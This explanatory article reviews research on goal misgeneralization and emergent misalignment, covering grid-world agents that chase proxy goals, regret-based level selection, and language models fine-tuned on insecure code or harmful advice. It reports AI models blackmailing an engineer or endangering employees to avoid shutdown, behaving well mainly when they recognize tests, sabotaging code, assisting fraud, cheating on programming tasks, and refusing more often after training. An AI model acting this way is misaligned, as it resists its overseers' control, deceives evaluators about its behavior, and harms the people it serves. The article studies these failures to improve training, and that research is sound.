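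The theorem shows that training could accept such a policy, but not that it will find one. Training could also accept one when α exceeds ε. If pursuing the proxy adds a loss of only 0.2 in each distinguishing level, the average loss at α = 5% is 1%, which is within an error of ε = 2%.

To find out how many distinguishing levels training needs in practice, the researchers built three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. They started with domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed source, and varied the percentage of distinguishing levels.

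| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Percentage needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, where ordinary levels have 3 and 10 | About 10% |

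Below these percentages, agents still did well in ordinary levels and pursued the proxy successfully in distinguishing ones, so they were not simply incompetent.

The fraction of mazes that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy seems to matter more here than their number. Training in the corner world lasted 200 million steps, or roughly 1.6 million mazes at 128 steps each. When 1% of the mazes contradicted the proxy, the agents saw about 16,000 of them and still misgeneralized. Since every maze was new, this probably happened because the training signal was weak, not because the agents memorized the exceptions.

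The percentages depend on the agent's input and the length of training, so they would not carry over to other systems. In the dish world, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. When they encoded each once, agents were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. The repeated encoding had an effect like that of an easily available shortcut in image networks. Longer training also helped somewhat, as the theorem would suggest, since it reduces ε. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With fewer, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than those trained with the best alternatives described below.

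Training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy don't always have to resemble the situations an agent will meet later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around one corner of a maze, agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

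### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

If distinguishing levels are rare, a training method could look for them and use them more often. It can do this without anyone knowing the proxy in advance by using the agent's *regret* in each level, which is the best possible return minus the return the agent gets.

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.1%. The best possible return is 0.999^19, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is about 0.98. If the cheese is in that corner, the same policy has zero regret. Regret is also zero if the cheese is unreachable, because no policy could do better.

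*Minimax regret training* sets an adversary that chooses levels against the agent. The adversary tries to maximize regret and the agent tries to minimize it. In practice, the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested work as follows:

1. Generate new levels and estimate the agent's regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.
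4. Repeat, so that levels the agent has mastered give way to ones it still handles badly.

This method is called prioritized level replay. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces a more flexible method, ACCEL, which also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall. One rare distinguishing level can then produce many similar ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ideal minimax regret training prevents goal misgeneralization. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is best in every level and so has zero regret. A policy within ε of that ideal has regret of at most ε even in the levels the adversary chooses. Its average regret is therefore at most ε for any mixture of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. If the adversary is itself slightly worse than ideal, the bound loosens in proportion.

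The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything it needs to choose well, because some regret is then unavoidable. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the adversary may keep choosing levels where regret can't fall further, while the agent stops improving on other levels. The paper proposes a refined objective to address this.

Training on the levels with the lowest return fails badly. In the corner world, usually about 80% of the stored levels were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels, and the agents didn't even learn to handle ordinary mazes.

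In the experiments, regret-based methods usually chose distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. All of them worked in the corner world when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a separate program. This combination was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero percentage tested, down to 0.001%. A plot of one agent from each setting still showed some positions where the mouse failed to reach the cheese.

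### When the adversary misses the important levels

Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible return. These experiments usually used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level instead. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the world of keys and chests. Distinguishing levels there had only three chests, so agents seldom got a high return by luck. If an agent has never opened more than one chest in a level where it could open three, its estimated regret is close to zero whenever it opens one.

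Poor regret estimates are a wider problem. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that common estimates followed an agent's success rate more closely than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. True regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it. They also tried scoring levels by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the success rate, which favors levels that an agent solves about half the time.

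*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studied mazes where a few levels were much harder than the rest because a locked door blocked the only path. Methods that relied on randomly generated levels failed as the mazes grew. Mead and colleagues did better with a new regret estimate and a trained generator that builds each level while the agent explores it.

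Neither study tested these improvements against a proxy goal, and they might not help there. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate of zero when the cheese is elsewhere, so p(1 − p) is also zero. Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid training on impossible ones. The more reliably an agent pursues the proxy, the more its results on solvable levels that distinguish the two goals resemble its results on impossible levels. Exploration can reveal the difference if the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by chance, but this is less likely in large or complicated levels.

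Even with perfect estimates, a training method can't select levels that never appear. Agents misgeneralized under every method when the training source had no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's edits couldn't create any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even though the source still had no distinguishing levels.

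### Can designers supply the right situations and rewards?

Levels that separated a proxy from the intended goal were easy to generate in the grid worlds, because moving one object was enough. Designers of a more complex system don't need to know which proxy it might learn, but they do need a simulator or other source of situations varied enough to separate that proxy from the goal. The missing variation may look irrelevant. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and language models learned to respond to the style. Separating style from harmfulness would have required harmful requests in both styles.

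*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes checking for such gaps by testing systems on objectives left out of training, as well as on new examples of the training objective. It treats each of these objectives as a stand-in for what designers want. This could expose a proxy that ordinary tests miss, but only if one of the extra tests distinguishes it from the intended goal.

The reward also has to be correct in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. In the grid worlds, the program could always detect whether the mouse had reached the cheese. Many systems instead learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an outcome is. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model can have a low average error on its data and still lead to a policy with large regret, mainly because optimization takes the agent into situations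 that were rare in the data.

A reward model trained only on mazes with cheese in the corner could learn to reward the corner itself. A mouse that correctly went to cheese elsewhere would then appear to have high regret. Minimax regret training would select mazes with cheese outside the corner and teach the mouse to ignore the cheese. This error is plausible because the CoinRun critic learned to value the wall instead of the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish it from a proxy, and look for behavior that is safe despite that uncertainty.

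## Do the values of language models generalize better after varied training?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions or people's interests.

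The training data had one kind of task and one kind of fault. If only varied training produced general solutions, the model would have learned to write insecure code and nothing else.

A dataset of only bad medical advice fits at least two rules, giving bad advice about medicine and giving bad advice about everything. No example in it separates the two, just as no CoinRun training level separated reaching the coin from running right. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why training tends to produce the broad rule.

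### A model that gives bad advice only about medicine

*Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, an earlier write-up of the research, reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not confine the problem to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Diluting the bad advice about twelvefold eliminated the general misalignment, but also nearly all of the bad medical advice.

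A penalty worked better. The researchers collected questions on other subjects and penalized the model for answering them differently than it had before fine-tuning:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects).

The *KL divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general ones. So the model could learn the narrow rule, but ordinary training didn't lead to it.

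To compare the efficiency of the two solutions, the researchers scaled each one's changes to the weights up and down and recorded the loss on bad medical advice at every size. The broad solution usually needed smaller changes to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's at any size. This resembles circuit efficiency in modular addition. To compare stability, they mixed noise into each solution:

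x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where x is the change to the weights, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε is the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. The training loss rose faster for the narrow solution. The researchers also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on bad medical advice. The models became broadly misaligned.

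The difference in loss is not very surprising by itself, because the narrow solution also had to satisfy the penalty, and an extra requirement usually worsens the fit to the other data. The last test is more informative because it shows that gradient descent moves away from the narrow rule even when it starts there.

To explain why a rule for all topics fits medical examples better than a rule about medicine, one of the researchers suggested that a model using the narrow rule has to judge whether each question is medical, and that the loss is very sensitive to rare misjudgments. Suppose a model using the broad rule always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.11. A model using the narrow rule does the same on 98% of the questions but mistakes the other 2% for non-medical ones, perhaps because they concern jaw pain and could be about dentistry.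 If it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.01 on those questions, its average loss is about 0.20. The researchers had not yet tested this idea.

The number of different medical examples also mattered. Models trained repeatedly on about four examples, or on 15 to 25 when they had more adjustable weights, could learn a narrow rule, though they gave bad medical advice much less often. As in modular addition, a few examples may be easier to memorize than to generalize from, while more distinct examples favor the general solution, which here is the harmful one.

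### What makes the broad rule cheap?

One small change to the weights affects medicine, politics and violence together, which efficiency doesn't explain. A likely source is *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from the web and other collections. In that text, a character who does harm in one way often does harm in others, so a model can predict such characters better if it represents their traits together. Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad solution had more influence than the narrow one on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining.

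The details remain contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). One account attributes the effect to *persona features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a type of character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this by strengthening such features one at a time in models that weren't misaligned. Strengthening a feature for a harmful, unrestricted character made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The web documents that most strongly activated the influential features were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material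 did, so the form of the data matters as well as its content.

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation. Networks store features in overlapping patterns, so they argue that strengthening one feature also strengthens any harmful features that overlap with it. Removing the training examples closest to harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did.

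In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model simply acquires an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent relationship between the two. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half without changing the content.

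The correlation overstates how well distance predicts an individual answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions. For three of the four training datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which might itself lead to worse answers.

The persona, overlap and distance accounts differ on the mechanism, but all attribute the breadth of the effect to representations the model had before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some further evidence for this. Across questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores had a modest correlation, about 0.3, with the pretrained model's scores. Zhang and colleagues also varied how the learning rate changed during one fine-tuning task but found no clearly narrower solution with a similar training loss.

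However, they also found that fine-tuning on chemistry answers from a public website produced broad misalignment even when readers had rated the answers highest, though low-rated answers produced more. Some of the misalignment these tests detect may therefore come from losing earlier safety training rather than from learning something harmful.

Misalignment is also hard to measure. Many studies use between a handful and about fifty test questions. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 questions on eight kinds of misbehavior. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so "broad misalignment" may cover several general solutions.

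### Adding good data can teach a condition

A natural remedy is to mix good data with the bad, so that a model can't fit the training set by always misbehaving. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with recipes in *Conditional misalignment*. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained poison, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. After training on them, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when the researchers changed a message about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

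The same pattern appeared when GPT-4o was trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when asked to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code in its training data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also left some misalignment that code-like requests could bring out.

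The good data ruled out the rule "always misbehave" but was consistent with "misbehave when the request resembles the bad examples." Only good answers to similar requests, such as safe fish recipes, could be evidence against the second rule.

It isn't clear why mixing hid the misalignment here but not in the experiment by Soligo and colleagues, where a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Code formatting may be an easier condition to learn than the subject of a question. But the fish recipes count against that explanation, because they differed from the safe recipes only in subject.

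### Identical fine-tuning, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that earlier training can determine which general rule a model learns from the same examples. A *model spec* is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to valuing affordable, accessible things, and the other to a preference for American culture.

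Researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on documents about a spec that favored affordability, and another copy on documents about a pro-American spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had weaker effects without the cheese conversations, so the fine-tuning strengthened them. But variety in the fine-tuning can't explain the difference between the copies, because both were fine-tuned on the same conversations, which covered only cheese.

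A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why more cheese data wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose earlier training makes affordability 99 times as plausible a reason for the preferences as American culture. If both reasons fit every conversation equally well, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 however many conversations there are. If we then add cases that each fit the American reason ten times as well, two of them bring the ratio to about 1 to 1, and a third brings it to about 1 to 10. Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example illustrates how pretraining can determine which rule a model learns when the data fits both equally well, and how a few informative cases can change the result.

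Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting on its own does harm to protect itself or its goals. In their tests, the model handles a company's email, learns that it may soon be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. They trained two models on documents about a spec that discussed such motives, then on simple conversations that showed good behavior. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations with written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. But with enough of those conversations, the second model did about as well without the documents.

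Pretraining itself can have a similar effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training text said about AI. Each test question described a dilemma and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained on text that included about 1% artificial documents about AI systems behaving well in such situations. On questions that the documents did not target, the rates were 40% and 6%.

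The difference lasted through identical later training in conversation and safety. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the misalignment rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained with the added documents. Documents about AI systems behaving badly had a less consistent effect. They raised the rate to 51% on the questions they targeted but left it unchanged on the others, and after later training, the model trained with them was less misaligned than the ordinary one. In the tests, models only chose between two described actions, so the results may reflect what a model expects an AI to do more than what it would do as an agent.

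### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced agentic misalignment in its Claude models. In earlier tests, Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without *tools*, the programs and functions an agent uses to act. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude therefore treated the tests as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

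The table shows how further training changed the rate of misaligned actions by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate is an average over tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with better explanations of the reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
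| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get better explanations, the researchers told the model to think carefully about ethics when writing the training responses, then removed the instructions before training. Both versions used similar situations, and Claude avoided the misaligned action in every response, so the drop from 15% to 3% is hard to attribute to more varied situations or better actions. The quality of the explanations also mattered in the advice data. When Claude didn't rewrite the responses to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

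The advice data was less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It still worked with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehavior. Training on data close to the tests generalized less well. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

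Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety more directly. They took training conversations that mostly contained harmful requests, left the users' messages unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that didn't help with the task, along with longer and more varied *system prompts*, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. When they included these versions in reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on the agentic tests, though it had not practiced acting as an agent. They describe the reduction in misalignment as substantial in the introduction, but describe the improvement as "small but significant" in the results section.

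The experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the system prompts, because the researchers added both. Some of the prompts were also meant to make the harmful request seem acceptable, so the model trained on harder cases as well as more varied ones.

### Good behavior learned from health questions

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* whether good behavior could generalize from narrow training, as bad behavior does. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. They also trained a comparison model on the usual data with the same amount of computation. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage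 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In another run, the replacement data came only from health conversations. That model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On impossible programming tasks, for example, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%. The gains of 9.1 and 11.3 points come from different sets of tests, so comparing them can't show whether training in 12 domains works better than training in one.

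A model trained on the same multi-domain conversations, but rewarded only for being generally helpful and following instructions, did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The new kinds of conversation therefore had little measurable effect without a reward for the traits.

Some of the gains came with more refusals. The model trained on the traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

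As with insecure code, training in one domain had effects in many others. Pretraining could explain this too. If a model already represents honesty as a trait that people show across subjects, rewarding honesty about health may strengthen it elsewhere. But health conversations, though limited to one subject, can involve many kinds of uncertainty, pressure and conflicting interests, so the result doesn't show that variety is unimportant.

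### Better values, or better recognition of tests?

A model could also score well by learning to recognize tests. If every situation in safety training looks like a test, "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" earn the same reward. They would still earn the same reward if training added more situations in the same style.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized many tests and would "generally behave unusually well after making this observation," according to Anthropic's report, which is quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail-type tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognized them, according to a passage that Willison quotes. These are the two released models that Anthropic had trained on situations close to those tests, which hints at the cause but doesn't establish it. Anthropic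 later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

This bears on a proposal, debated in online forums, to extend safety training to rare, serious decisions, such as whether to evade human control. Supporters argue that developers shouldn't count on lessons from small tasks carrying over to such decisions. Critics answer that invented high-stakes situations tend to look artificial, so the training may teach a model to spot them. They cite Sonnet 4.5 as an example.

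One reply is to vary the contexts much more, so that the situations no longer share a recognizable style. But it is hard to know which differences affect the model's behavior. For instance, it might distinguish honesty in general from honesty when someone can check. A model that treated any unusual and important decision as a possible test might also behave well in real emergencies, but relying on this would be risky.

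Some evidence suggests that recognizing tests doesn't explain all of the improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, points out that the model also behaved better in tests it could not have told apart from ordinary use. Jagadeesh and colleagues included 16 tests based on real user data, and the model trained on the traits did better on 14 of them. Its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37 tests. Artificial tests may therefore exaggerate the improvement, although the two groups could also differ in difficulty or in what they measure.

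New failures have also appeared outside the original blackmail scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models, acting as agents, sabotaged code or assisted fraud. These case studies show that such behavior can still occur in situations the earlier tests didn't cover, but they can't establish how often.
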